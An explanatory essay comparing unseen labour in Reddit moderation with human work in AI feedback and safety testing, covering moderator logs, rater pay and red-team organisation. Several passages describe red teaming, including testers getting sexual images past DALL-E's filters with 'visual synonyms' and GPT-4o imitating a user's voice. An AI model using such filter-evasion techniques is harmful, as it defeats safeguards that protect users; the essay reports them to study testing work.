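# Invisible work in social-media moderation and in AI safety testing: does the comparison hold?

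## What is invisible work, and which human work goes into AI safety?

Invisible work is work that a system depends on but that the people who use, study or pay for the system do not see, record or count as work. Feminists first used the term for unpaid housework. Later writers extended it to the work of nurses, office clerks, laboratory technicians and online forum moderators. A 2022 study of private moderator logs on Reddit, a site made up of volunteer-run discussion forums, found that much of what moderators do leaves no public trace.

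AI developers also rely on people whom the public rarely meets. Some rate a model's answers so the developer can train it on their ratings, some attack the model to find its weak points, and some build and run tests for dangerous abilities. Whether the Reddit finding applies to them depends partly on what "invisible" means, and sociologists have defined it in several ways.

### The idea of invisible work

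Daniels (1987) argued in *Invisible Work* that in everyday speech, work means what a person has to do to get paid. Women lose out under that definition because much of what they do is unpaid, and their duties at home limit the paid work they can take on. Because people think everyone ought to contribute to society by working, those whose efforts fall outside the definition also look idle. Daniels, a sociologist, wanted to widen the concept to include the effort of organising daily life and keeping institutions going. Housework is invisible in the sense that the family sees it but does not call it work.

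Paid work can be invisible too. *Reflections on a Work-Oriented Design Project* (Blomberg, Suchman and Trigg, 1994) describes a large law firm that defended companies in lawsuits. A single case could involve hundreds of thousands of paper documents from the client's files. Junior lawyers picked out the ones the firm had to hand to the other side. An office of temporary workers then coded each of those, entering details such as its type, date and sender in a database so that the firm could find it again. A senior lawyer told the researchers that for this step, ideally, "you hire chimpanzees", and that lawyers would then read everything again "with their brain turned on".

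The researchers, who worked for Xerox, had not come across the coding while they were with the lawyers. When they went to watch the coders, many of whom had university degrees, they found them making judgements all day. A coder got a box of loose pages and had to work out where one document ended and the next began. Paper clips were not a reliable guide, so the coder had to read each page closely enough to tell whether it belonged with the pages around it. Dates also took judgement. If the parties wrote an agreement on one day, signed it on another and faxed it on a third, the coder had to pick the date that would most help a lawyer searching the file. Meanwhile, the firm's managers were thinking of closing the office and sending the coding to the Philippines to save money, and the technology director asked the researchers not to tell the coders' supervisor.

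This case covers only one firm, and the researchers had some reason to look for skill there because they hoped to design software for the coders. The boxes and the dates are still convincing. Suchman returned to the case in her 1995 article *Making Work Visible*. According to AcaWiki's summary, she explains that observers who are distant from a job, in the organisation or in social position, can reduce it to a stereotype.

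"No work is inherently either visible or invisible," wrote Star and Strauss (1999) in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*. People see work only through indicators, such as a finished object or a straining muscle, and these indicators change with the setting. The podcast site Talking About Organizations sorts the article's cases by whether the worker, the product of the work, or both are invisible. An employer sees the clean floor but treats the cleaner as a "non-person". By contrast, Maddison, Brooks and colleagues (2022) point out in *'They Exist but They Don't Exist'* that everybody on a ward sees the nurse, but the effort of building a relationship with the patient goes unnoticed. Similarly, a test result can be published without saying who ran the test, and testers can be thanked by name without any description of their work.

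Hatton (2017), in *Mechanisms of Invisibility*, asked what pushes work out of sight and found three mechanisms, which often act together:

- Cultural: people take a skill for a natural gift, as with caring for someone or smiling at a rude customer, so they expect the result and overlook the effort.
- Spatial: the work happens somewhere that society does not regard as a workplace, such as a home or a prison.
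- Legal: the law's definition of employment leaves the work out, because it is unpaid, illegal or off the books. Where the state does not regulate work, little systematic knowledge of it builds up.

Maddison and colleagues applied this scheme to a difficult case, the personal assistants who help disabled people in their jobs. They interviewed 17 assistants and 15 disabled workers in Britain. The assistants are paid and work in the same office as everyone else. But the arrangement succeeds only if colleagues see the disabled worker as the one doing the job, so the assistants put effort into going unnoticed. Official figures show that 10,720 people received a government grant for a support worker in 2019–2020, but they do not break down the support.

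For Hatton, work is invisible when these mechanisms devalue it economically. A well-paid AI safety specialist whom no report mentions would therefore not be doing invisible work by Hatton's definition, but would be by the broader one, which depends only on whether people see, record or count the work.

The closest parallel to AI testing is science, where outsiders also see a report and have to guess at the work behind it. *The Invisible Technician* (Shapin, 1989) describes the paid assistants of early English science, who handled much of the apparatus but whom the published accounts seldom name. Sometimes a private record of the work survives. In *Dies ist kein Grenzobjekt*, the German edition of an essay on her own research, Star (2010) recalls opening a notebook of David Ferrier, a nineteenth-century physiologist who had operated on a monkey's brain and was trying to measure the effect.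 Blood and preservative stain the pages, and the handwriting wobbles and runs off the edge where Ferrier apparently had to chase the animal. His report of the experiment is clean and doesn't mention the chase.

Star also read forms on which the families of epileptic patients had recorded seizures for the doctors. The forms had boxes for times and symptoms. The families used the margins for details that didn't fit in the boxes, such as eating too much hot soup or riding alone in a carriage. The doctors ignored these notes.

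### What people do to make a model safer

A language model first learns from a vast amount of writing to predict the next piece of text. That alone does not teach it to follow instructions or refuse to help someone build a bomb. Developers teach it much of this with human feedback, meaning people's ratings, comparisons, example answers and scoring criteria.

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
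2. The model produces two answers to the same request. A person reads both, with written guidelines to hand, and picks the better one. Many people do this many times.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives every answer a score.
4. The developer trains the first model to produce answers that score highly.

The third step usually rests on a simple formula. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

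$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean even odds. The chance that a rater prefers A is about 73% if A leads by one point and about 88% if it leads by two. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices as well as possible. Some variants skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons. In others, people write the scoring criteria and a model applies them. This is one form of AI feedback, in which a model provides ratings or criticism in place of a human rater.

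The formula from the second step uses only which answer won. A rater who spent twenty minutes checking a medical claim and one who clicked after five seconds supply the same piece of data, unless the software also records the time. Much as with the coder who had three possible dates, the result is a single entry that does not show how hard it was to make.

Red teaming means testing a model by trying to make it behave badly. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI organises this work with outside experts. Staff first decide which risks to examine and whom to recruit. For the language model GPT-4, they prioritised natural science, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own and seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, they gave more weight to disinformation and biased images. They then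 choose which version to give the testers. An early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, while a nearly finished one shows what gets past the safeguards. Staff also write instructions and give testers access through the ordinary product, a programming interface (API) or a special platform that shows several answers side by side.

The testers then try out the model. Some choose what to try, and others follow a scenario. Testers of DALL-E found they could get sexual images past its filters with "visual synonyms", requests for things that look like the forbidden content, and OpenAI strengthened the filters before release. In some tests, GPT-4o, a model that can talk, imitated the user's own voice when it answered. Models can also generate attacks, and staff sometimes have people write a first set of prompts and a model produce more like them.

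OpenAI asks each red teamer to write up the findings, usually in a set format. Ahmad and colleagues list the common elements as the prompt and the model's response, the type of problem, a risk level, and notes on how the tester arrived at that level. These all describe a finding, and the list doesn't include the tester's hours or the attacks that failed. Star's seizure forms had the same limitation, though the notes field at least gives red teamers some room to add more.

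A safety evaluation is a more structured test of whether a model has dangerous abilities or behaves unsafely. A team decides what would worry them, writes tasks that would reveal it, and sets a rule for marking the results. They run the model through the tasks, often several times, and a person, a program or another model does the marking. The team then compares the score with a limit, an earlier model's score or a human's performance. Some evaluations grow out of red teaming. Ahmad and colleagues note that once testers have found questions a model should refuse, a developer can keep checking whether later versions still refuse them. Even when the marking is automatic, people have to choose the tasks, work out the right answers, and decide whether a low score means that the model lacks the ability or that the test failed to reveal it.

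Developers report the outcome in a system card, the document that sets out a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. Customers, researchers and governments can use it to judge a model they cannot inspect themselves. OpenAI has described its red teaming in the cards for several models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1. Ahmad and colleagues write that a developer "might choose to disclose" which versions the testers saw and when, what categories of risk they covered, what backgrounds they had, and a few examples that influenced decisions. These details also help readers judge the model, but system cards were not designed as employment records, and a card can serve its purpose well while giving little idea of how much work people did.

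### Disclosed, logged and unlogged work

Many public toilets have a cleaning sheet on the back of the door, which the cleaner initials every hour. Any visitor can read it, so the cleaning it records is disclosed work, meaning work that the organisation responsible has reported publicly. The cleaner also taps a card on entering the building, and the cleaning company's computer stores the time. Visitors cannot see that computer, so the part of the shift that appears only there is logged but undisclosed work. During the same shift, the cleaner helps a lost child find the front desk and waits ten minutes for someone to bring the supply cupboard key. No system records either of these, so they are unlogged work.

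A red teamer's week might divide in the same way. The system card includes a sentence about outside experts testing whether the model would help with cyberattacks. The developer keeps the tester's conversations with the model and written findings on its servers. An evening spent thinking up an attack, or discussing it with a colleague, is not recorded anywhere.

Researchers need different methods to study the two hidden layers. With access to a log, they can count the work recorded in it, as the Reddit researchers did with moderators' actions and as Star could with Ferrier's notebook a century after it was written. To learn about work that was never logged, they have to watch people or ask them, which is how Blomberg and colleagues learned about the boxes of loose pages. Work can also move from one layer to the other, as when a company installs a time tracker and some unlogged work becomes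 logged. That work stays undisclosed until the company publishes data about it.

### Unseen, unrecorded or undervalued

People who call work invisible may mean that others do not see it, that nobody records it, or that it earns too little money or respect. These often go together, but showing one does not prove the others. At the law firm, the lawyers did not see the coders' work and thought little of it, yet the database held an entry for every document the coders processed. Families see housework every day, but nobody records it or pays a wage for it. The personal assistants had wages and contracts, but went unnoticed because they were good at their job.

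In AI, too, if a system card leaves out the people who rated a model's answers, the developer has not disclosed their work there, but someone may still have logged their hours, and their pay can't be inferred from the omission. A low hourly rate is evidence of how much the work is valued, but doesn't show whether it was recorded. A data vendor, a company that recruits and manages such workers for AI developers, may time a rater to the second and still regard the job as mindless.

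Apart from the harm that exposure can do, people would gain different things from being seen. Blomberg and colleagues noticed that the lawyers' days contained plenty of tedium, which the lawyers ruefully admitted when someone pointed it out. They argued that a fuller account brings recognition of skill to people whose work others trivialise, and takes away some of the mystery from work that others mythologise. A system card could leave out both a contractor who rates answers and a well-known security expert who attacks the model. A fuller account might earn the contractor some credit for judgement that outsiders mistake for clicking, and might show how much of the expert's time goes on trying small variations of an attack that does not work.

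## What did private moderator logs show that public traces did not?

Reddit's volunteer moderators write their forum's rules, decide who may take part, and check posts and comments that users have reported or automatic filters have caught.

When a moderator removes a comment, the word "removed" takes its place, so readers can see that someone stepped in, but a comment the moderator approves looks like any other. Researchers studying moderation at scale mostly counted what they could download, such as removed comments. They usually couldn't tell which comments moderators had approved, as Samory pointed out in *On Positive Moderation Decisions* (2021), so they compared removed comments with whatever was still online, which a moderator may never have read.

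Each Reddit community has a moderator log, an automatic list of who did what, when, and to which post or user. Only that community's moderators can open the log, and they cannot edit it. Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022) obtained the logs of 126 communities for *All That's Happening behind the Scenes* and worked out how much of the logged activity an outsider could have found.

### The logs and the visibility scale

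Moderators in 84 of the communities had already invited a bot named publicmodlogs, which posts their logs publicly. The researchers also picked 400 communities at random and wrote to their moderators. Thirty-six teams agreed to share their logs, and six more joined because they had a moderator in common with one of the 36. The communities ranged from about 5,000 subscribers to more than 15 million.

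The logs recorded over three million actions by 967 accounts. The researchers identified 39 of the accounts as bots, programs that moderators set up to act automatically. The best known, AutoModerator, can remove every comment that contains a listed word. Many bots have "bot" or "auto" in their names. To find others, the researchers looked at accounts that had taken more than 3,000 actions in a day, and asked the moderators when unsure.

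The logs contained 64 types of action. Two of the researchers and a content moderation specialist graded each type on a three-point scale by how much effort an outsider would need to discover it.

Easily visible actions, which take no effort to find, include removing a comment, locking a thread, pinning a comment to the top of a thread, and adding a badge that marks a comment as a moderator's. Potentially visible actions take some effort to find. A removed post disappears from the community's front page, but someone who has its address can still visit it and see that the text is gone. Rule changes are also potentially visible, because an outsider could save copies of the rules and compare them. Invisible actions, which are practically impossible to find, include approving a comment, dismissing a report and banning a user. Only the banned user gets a private message about the ban.

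These grades are judgements by three graders, two of whom were moderators, and some are debatable. In principle, a reader could notice an approval by remembering that the post had been missing earlier. The researchers still graded approvals as invisible because AutoModerator often removes a post as soon as it goes up, leaving readers nothing to remember.

The logs were also only partly private. Moderators in 84 of the 126 communities had made theirs public, at least to anyone who knew where to look, while the other 42 communities' logs were undisclosed. The scale does not reflect this difference because it grades what someone could find without the log, so an approval counts as invisible even where the log is public. Many of the 84 communities covered niche subjects or strongly opposed censorship. Moderators who dislike censorship may be quicker to approve what a filter has caught, which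 would raise the invisible share. The other 42 communities are more varied, but they chose to take part, and nine in ten of the teams the researchers first wrote to did not.

### Who left the public traces

In the median community, 43% of human moderators' actions were invisible even to someone using every available tool. Another 23% were easily visible, so someone who only read the community's pages would have missed 77%. The invisible share varied widely between communities, from 9% to 94%.

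Bots took 73% of the 25,812 actions that the logs recorded on an average day, and they mostly did things that people can see. Li and colleagues list daily counts for each type of action, leaving out some rare ones. They do not add up the counts for each grade, but doing so gives these totals:

| Grade | Human actions a day | Bot actions a day | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily visible | 2,299 | 13,877 | 14% |
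| Potentially visible | 1,760 | 3,514 | 33% |
| Invisible | 2,759 | 275 | 91% |

Humans took 2,299 of the 16,176 easily visible actions, but 2,759 of the 3,034 invisible ones. Counting every visible action as human would therefore credit people with many actions that bots took, including 4,508 of the 5,985 comment removals on an average day. The resulting count would be more than twice the true number of human actions in the table.

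Excluding the bots leads to the opposite mistake of underestimating how much moderators do, because the 2,299 visible human actions are only about a third of the 6,818 in the table. (The proportion is higher than the median of 23% because busy communities count for more in a total.) Li and colleagues were referring to this undercount when they wrote that studying only visible work "drastically underestimates" human labour.

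One community in the sample held back nearly everything for checking. AutoModerator made 90 removals for every 100 comments submitted, and moderators then reviewed the removed comments and restored the acceptable ones. A visitor would see ordinary comments and not know that a person had read and approved them.

Removals of posts and comments still accounted for about 60% of human actions in the median community, while approvals accounted for 34%. But approving was the most common kind of work in 43 of the 126 communities, and in one of them it made up 92% of what the moderators did.

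Some approvals correct a bot's mistake. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.3 million approvals and removals from 24 communities with public logs. About one in seven involved a disagreement between moderators, human or automatic. In 93% of the cases where a bot acted first and a human had the last word, the bot had removed a comment and a human had then approved it. In one case, a racism filter caught a comment in which a user jokingly called themselves a "europoor". Once a moderator restores a comment like this, neither the mistake nor the correction is visible.

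Alipour and colleagues give two conflicting figures for how many of the disputes involved bots, almost half in one place and 87% in another. They also found that bots took 44% of actions overall, compared with 73% in the earlier study. The gap is partly because they counted only approvals and removals, which leaves out the pinned and badge-marked comments that bots produce in bulk. With the same restriction, the bots' share in the earlier study falls to about 62%. The remaining difference may be because Alipour and colleagues studied mainly political or controversial communities.

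Leaving out approvals can also make researchers' tools less accurate. Samory used public logs from 49 communities to compare approved comments with removed ones and with comments that no moderator had reviewed. The approved comments resembled the removed ones more than the unreviewed ones in subject, toxicity and other respects. Automatic filters trained only on removed and unreviewed comments would have removed more than half of the comments that moderators had approved.

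Public traces remain useful for some questions. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) studied how users behaved after receiving a public explanation for a removal, using 11.8 million cases. They chose Reddit partly because they considered moderators' actions and identities "directly observable" there. That is reasonable for public explanations but not for approvals or bans. Even with the explanations, they had to guess from an account's name whether it belonged to a bot, a person or the whole team. If a moderator posts through the team's account, readers can't see who made the decision.

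Reddit's reports also concentrate on removals and sanctions. In a 2023 filing with California's attorney general, Reddit says its regular transparency reports cover removed content, suspended accounts and legal requests.

### From actions to hours

A count of actions does not show how long the work takes. Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022), in *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work*, used the same logs to estimate the time. The log records when an action ends but not when the moderator started it, so they measured the time since that moderator's previous action. If more than 60 seconds had passed, they assumed a new session had begun.

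Suppose a moderator approves a comment at 8:00:00, removes another at 8:00:15 and bans its author at 8:00:50. She then reads a long argument and removes a comment from it at 8:07. The method counts 15 seconds for the first removal and 35 for the ban. The approval has no earlier action to measure from, and the last removal comes after too long a gap, so the method assigns each her median time for that type of action. If her median for a removal is 15 seconds, the method counts the six minutes she spent reading as only 15 seconds.

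Some cap is necessary because she might have been doing something else during those six minutes. The researchers tried 30, 60, 90 and 120 seconds and chose 60 because the median gap stopped changing much at that point. But this rule removes the most time from the decisions that people thought about longest.

By this measure, most moderators did very little, with a median of 10 seconds a day and a mean of 68. The busiest tenth spent between 3 and 40 minutes a day and accounted for 68% of the total. In one large news community, a single moderator took 72% of the human actions. Reddit shows users a list of each community's moderators, but the length of that list is a poor guide to how many people do the work.

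To generalize from the sample to all of Reddit, the researchers used public measures available for every moderator. The most important was how many comments a moderator had marked with the badge. They defined active moderators as those who had left at least one such comment in their community between November 2020 and January 2021. In the sample, 378 people met this definition, and they had taken 97% of the actions. Across Reddit, 21,522 people met it.

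The researchers then fitted a regression, a formula that predicts one quantity from others, to the 378. In simplified form it was

$$\log T = a_c + b_c \log D + \text{other public measures} + \text{error}$$

Here $T$ is the moderator's daily time and $D$ is the daily number of badge-marked comments. The values $a_c$ and $b_c$ can vary by community $c$ because moderators use the badge more freely in some communities than in others. The other measures included the age of the account and the number of posts the community received. On average $b_c$ was 0.81, so a moderator with 10% more badge-marked comments spent about 8% more time moderating. The formula gave a total of 466 hours a day for all 21,522 active moderators, or about 78 seconds each.

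As a check, the researchers estimated how likely each active moderator was to end up in their sample, and gave more weight to sampled moderators who resembled those the sample had missed. The weighted average was 80 seconds a day, and the total for the site was between 359 and 611 hours. This supports extrapolating from the sample to all of Reddit, but it does not test the 60-second cap, because both calculations use the same session times.

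Badge-marked comments alone explained 44% of the variance in the time that moderators spent. A researcher with private logs for a few hundred people can therefore measure how closely a public sign tracks their work, then use that sign to estimate the work of people whose logs are closed. Li and colleagues suggest using badge-marked comments to find active moderators in future studies. Using them to judge one person would be risky, however, because they leave more than half of the variance unexplained. They also can't account for work that the logs leave out, because the researchers calibrated them against logged time.

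To put a dollar value on the hours, the researchers looked at rates on UpWork, a marketplace for freelancers, where they found 160 people offering content moderation and similar services. The 31 in the United States charged a median of $20 an hour. At that rate, 466 hours a day come to $3.4 million a year, or 2.8% of Reddit's revenue in 2019. The 50 in the Philippines charged a median of $6 an hour, which would make the same work worth $1 million a year.

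Northwestern University's *Unpaid social media moderators perform labor worth at least $3.4 million* presents the sum as a minimum. The hours are a minimum in that the method leaves out several kinds of work, although an estimate based on a sample could still be too high. The dollar figure is a minimum only if one accepts the American wage. According to the article, Li wanted to give moderators something to bargain with when they ask Reddit for better tools.

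An article in the Deccan Herald values Reddit moderators' work at $3 billion a year. It multiplies the 60,000 daily active moderators that Reddit reported for December 2023 by $50,000, roughly a full-time salary. The calculation includes nearly three times as many people as the 2022 study, but the two estimates differ mostly because the article treats all moderators as full-time workers.

### Work the logs do not contain

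Moderators also answer messages from users, argue with one another about decisions, and write the bots that do much of the visible work. The moderator log records none of this. Reddit keeps the messages, and a team's discussions may survive on a chat service such as Discord, but the moderators' thinking and much of their preparation are unlogged. *AppealMod* (2023) proposes a tool to reduce the burden that answering appeals can place on moderators by making appeals take more effort for users.

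Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, asked 110 moderators about the moderation queue, the page where Reddit collects reported and filtered items for review. Over 84% said they at least sometimes leave the queue to learn more before they decide. They read the surrounding thread, look into the user's history or check what other moderators have done. One moderator of a book community searches the web to check whether a cover belongs to a real book. Fifty-eight per cent said they consult colleagues while reviewing. If the moderator then approves the item, the log may show only a single entry for the approval. Some moderators also look at a difficult report and leave it for somebody else, which adds no entry to the log.

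The log sometimes overstates the amount of work. Three-quarters of the moderators had at some point handled a report while a colleague was working on it too. One complained that a single piece of content can produce three log entries. In Alipour and colleagues' data, almost 40% of the comments were logged because moderators had put a whole thread under review, so one decision could produce hundreds of entries.

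Reddit has used the number of actions to rank moderators. When it offered shares to its users in 2024, it put moderators with at least 5,000 actions in the second of six tiers and those with at least 500 in the fifth, according to terms quoted by Social Media Today. KQED reported that the actions could range from designing a new community to removing spam. A moderator who spent most evenings answering messages would have had fewer actions counted than one who cleared spam.

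The survey also gives some idea of how much time the logs may miss. Of the 110 moderators, 43 said they spend one to five hours a week on the work, 23 said six to ten, 20 said eleven to twenty, and 14 said more than twenty. Even at the low end of each range, they would work about 97 hours a day in total. Li and colleagues estimated 466 hours a day for a population almost 200 times as large.

The survey respondents differ from the moderators in the logs. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan recruited communities through people who post in forums about moderating, and those communities probably have keener moderators than most. Half of the respondents moderate two or more communities, whereas the logs covered only the communities in the sample. People may also overstate their hours. But more than half of the respondents reported at least six hours a week, while even the busiest moderators in the logs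 had less than five. The 60-second cap and the missing messages and discussions would make the logged hours lower than the reported ones, though neither study can show how much of the difference they explain.

The balance of the work may also have changed since then. Li and colleagues gathered their logs in 2020 and early 2021, and Alipour and colleagues excluded actions taken after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026), volunteer moderators say that AI-generated content has added substantially to their workload. Members expect them to work out whether a person or a model wrote a post. A moderator can spend a long time checking a post, decide that a person wrote it, and leave it unchanged.

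Li and colleagues suggest asking moderators to keep diaries to capture effort like this, but warn that exposing everything moderators do could invite surveillance and harassment. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan propose recording simple things such as how often a moderator leaves the queue, but expect many moderators would find even this invasive.

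## Who does the human work of safety testing and feedback?

Reddit's moderators all do much the same job, and none of them earns a wage for it. The people who test AI models and give feedback on them have less in common. They fall into roughly six groups:

| Group | Typical work | Who they work for |
|---|---|---|
| Raters and annotators | Compare or label a model's answers, following written guidelines | Data vendors and their subcontractors |
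| Professionals | Write ideal answers and scoring criteria in fields such as law or screenwriting | Data vendors, mostly on short contracts |
| Outside expert red teamers | Attack a model before release, each in their own speciality | Themselves, universities or security firms |
| Laboratory staff | Plan tests, attack models, report problems and suggest fixes | The developer |
| Government and non-profit evaluators | Test models for the public or for an agency | Public bodies, research institutes and charities |
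| Volunteers | Attack models at public events | Nobody |

People move between these groups, and between AI testing and moderation. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 67 people who moderate content, label data or attack models (red teaming) for a living. Nine of them did red teaming, and four of those also moderated content and labelled data.

### Pay across the workforce

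*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a recent survey of 160 US data workers by the trade union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, found median pay of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Part-time employees had a median of $14.60 an hour. Independent contractors had a median of $20.50, but no right to a minimum wage or overtime. The survey covers many kinds of data work, from rating search results to evaluating internet safety, so it can't show whether safety work pays better than other data work.

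Some raters work for the developer through layers of contractors. Google hires the vendor GlobalLogic, which employs some raters itself and gets others through at least seven staffing firms. Raters hired through the staffing firms often get no paid holiday.

Elsewhere, many raters are paid by the task. Oskarina Fuentes, who works for five labelling platforms from her home in Colombia, told AFP (2025), "We're like ghosts." She said she earns between 5 and 25 US cents per task. Even at 25 cents, she would have to finish a task every minute to match the American median.

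Professionals can earn far more. In October 2026, recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The vendor Mercor pays poets $150 an hour, as its chief executive discusses in Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*. But rates for similar work differ widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* used adverts from vendors' own job boards to compare roles in law, medicine and finance that were open to US residents in early December 2026. Surge AI typically offered $300 an hour, and Volga Partners $24.

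These are advertised rates, and even a high rate earns a worker little if the work stops after a week. In *I Work in Hollywood*, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler (2026) recounts doing 20 contracts for five platforms in eight months. Between February and April 2026, four platforms hired her for seven projects and dismissed her from all of them.

Pay is harder to establish for outside experts and laboratory staff. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) gives no figures for either group. OpenAI recruited more than 50 experts to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023. Gillespie and colleagues write that such partnerships reward experts with prestige, free use of the model or job opportunities "rather than dollars". Laboratory staff have the security of a permanent job, but they may not be able to refuse red-teaming requests, and confidentiality agreements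 may stop them from raising concerns in public.

Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and non-profits such as METR in the United States also test models. Some government testing has less standing. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed a man in China whose red team at a government research institute consisted of four part-time interns, and a crisis-management expert who had tested a government chatbot against a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms. Officials had also brought in experts to look for ideologically unwelcome answers, so safety testing there also covered politics.

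Unpaid volunteers do some of this work. At the hacking conference DEF CON in 2023, more than 2,000 people tried to make leading language models produce harmful content. They included security consultants and doctoral students, but also novices and even children, because the organisers had made it possible to take part without knowing how to program.

### One contractor's task

Katya, as the journalist Josh Dzieza calls her, had lost her content marketing career to AI when she saw a LinkedIn advert for copywriting at $45 an hour. Dzieza spoke with dozens of workers like her for The Verge, according to Longreads. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026) tells Katya's story in Chinese.

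The advert led her to Mercor, which says about 30,000 professionals work there each week. An AI interviewer named Melvin asked her about her CV while her laptop camera was on. A few weeks later, Mercor offered her a job. She had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

She joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were already working. For each task, they made up a question that someone might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer, and listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took several hours. Other workers checked the finished task before it went to the client.

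Developers want these lists because a program can check whether code runs, but it needs a set of criteria to grade an advertisement.

Managers never told Katya whose model she was training or what the project was for, and referred only to "the client". Two days after she started, the project paused, and a few days later a supervisor announced its cancellation. She had been saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat.

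Mercor soon offered her another project, rating a chatbot's conversations with real users on whether the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. Many of the users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. The briefing was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract, and she worked until she had to sleep. In response to Fowler's essay, Mercor said it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change" (quoted in Longreads, 2026).

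Vendors often conceal the client. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, describes projects advertised under a nickname, with workers required to sign a confidentiality agreement before starting. Some workers in Africa did tasks for the US military without knowing it. Other workers do know the client. GlobalLogic raters, for example, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they worked on Google's products. But Katya didn't know which company's system card to read, so she could not have recognised her own work in even a detailed one.

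Outsiders have traced some of these connections. SOMO's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026) identifies at least 30 intermediaries that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon alone uses 18. The five companies do not include OpenAI or Anthropic, though both have been clients of Mercor.

Katya's projects were general feedback work, but contractors do safety testing under similar arrangements. A former worker on Outlier, a platform owned by the vendor Scale AI, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about a project that allowed two hours for each attempt to make a model misbehave. Testers who hadn't succeeded by then earned nothing. This is one person's account, but if it is right, the project paid testers only when they made the model misbehave, even though two hours of failed attempts are also evidence about how safe a model is.

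### What workers say about conditions

AWU-CWA and TechEquity ran their survey between April and July 2025. They tested it on union members, shared it on social media and through workers' networks, then interviewed 15 respondents. In their invitation, *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, they said the results would support organisations "working to build worker power". People with complaints had more reason to respond, so the percentages may not apply to American data workers in general.

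Even so, respondents reported a lot of unpaid time. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when none were available. Just over half were not paid for the tests they had to pass to qualify for a project. Where a job set an expected time for each task, more than half of the workers said it was often too short to do the task accurately. One Telus rater said a video could last three hours, but the system allowed and paid for only five minutes.

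Seven in ten said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content, and 62% said they got no mental health support from it. Most could opt out of such content, but that didn't always feel like a real choice. A Telus worker who had watched videos of people dying said that after opting out "I might not be working at all".

Researchers can also reach workers through the platforms. According to WageIndicator's *Ghostwork*, the researcher Ter Hoeven posted a short survey as a task on several European platforms and received more than 5,000 responses. Many respondents were highly educated, and they were often migrants or had family to care for. This method doesn't depend on a union's contacts, but it misses people who have already left the platforms.

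The Data Workers' Inquiry has workers investigate their own jobs. Tech Policy Press traces the idea to a list of 100 questions that Karl Marx drew up for workers in 1880. The workers' testimony can reveal problems that researchers might not think to ask about, but it can't show how common they are.

The most serious allegations come from Africa and concern moderation and general data work, not safety testing in particular. Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates employers, reports that workers at outsourcing companies including Sama and Teleperformance have alleged conditions associated with forced labour and human trafficking. GIZ (2026), Germany's development agency, found that many data workers in Asia and Africa have no written terms of employment and fall outside national labour law.

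Amazon told SOMO that it works with suppliers to strengthen protections for workers. Appen said it had introduced fair pay rates in 2025 and offers counselling, and Scale AI said platforms let people choose when and how much they work. None of the three companies addressed unpaid waiting in these statements. When Dias asked Appen and Meta how they calculated pay on a fact-checking project in Brazil, both declined to answer. For *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier about workers' claims of unpaid wages. Outlier replied but did not answer the specific questions.

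### Red teaming compared with content moderation

Gillespie and colleagues argue that AI companies are repeating the history of social-media moderation. Their article is an essay, not a field study. All four work at Microsoft Research, and they write that they drew on their own earlier research and used no internal Microsoft information.

Moderators and red teamers deal with much the same harms, including hate speech, graphic violence, self-harm and child abuse. Social-media platforms realised that they needed moderators after users complained and journalists found things the platforms had missed, and AI developers have expanded red teaming under the same pressure.

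Platforms first asked their own engineers and other employees to decide what was harmful. Those employees often overlooked the abuse that women and minorities faced, because they had not experienced it. Later the platforms handed much of the work to contractors, often overseas, who had less protection and were harder for outsiders to trace. Gillespie and colleagues see the same shift happening in red teaming. In an early project, Anthropic hired several hundred untrained online workers and told them to "make the AI behave badly".

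Most large platforms now offer moderators mental health support, but many were slow to start. The essay's main practical argument is that AI companies could learn from this before their testers suffer the same harm.

The comparison is with paid moderators at large platforms. It may not extend to Reddit, where volunteer moderators have no outsourcing contract and some publish their own logs. The comparison also fits some red teamers better than others. Someone who checks a model's answers about hate groups has a lot in common with a moderator, while a chemist or a security specialist may test for weeks without seeing anything upsetting.

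### Inside the red teams

Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China, whom they found through LinkedIn, X, WeChat, Discord and referrals from earlier interviewees. The main interviews lasted 46 minutes on average. The group included company employees, outsourced testers, engineers who did red teaming alongside their usual job, and five university researchers. More than half had less than a year's experience, and only two were women.

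One tester described a day of reading about new threats, then planning and running tests, writing a report and suggesting improvements to other departments. In theory, red teamers attack a system while a separate "blue team" defends it, but in several organisations the same people did both.

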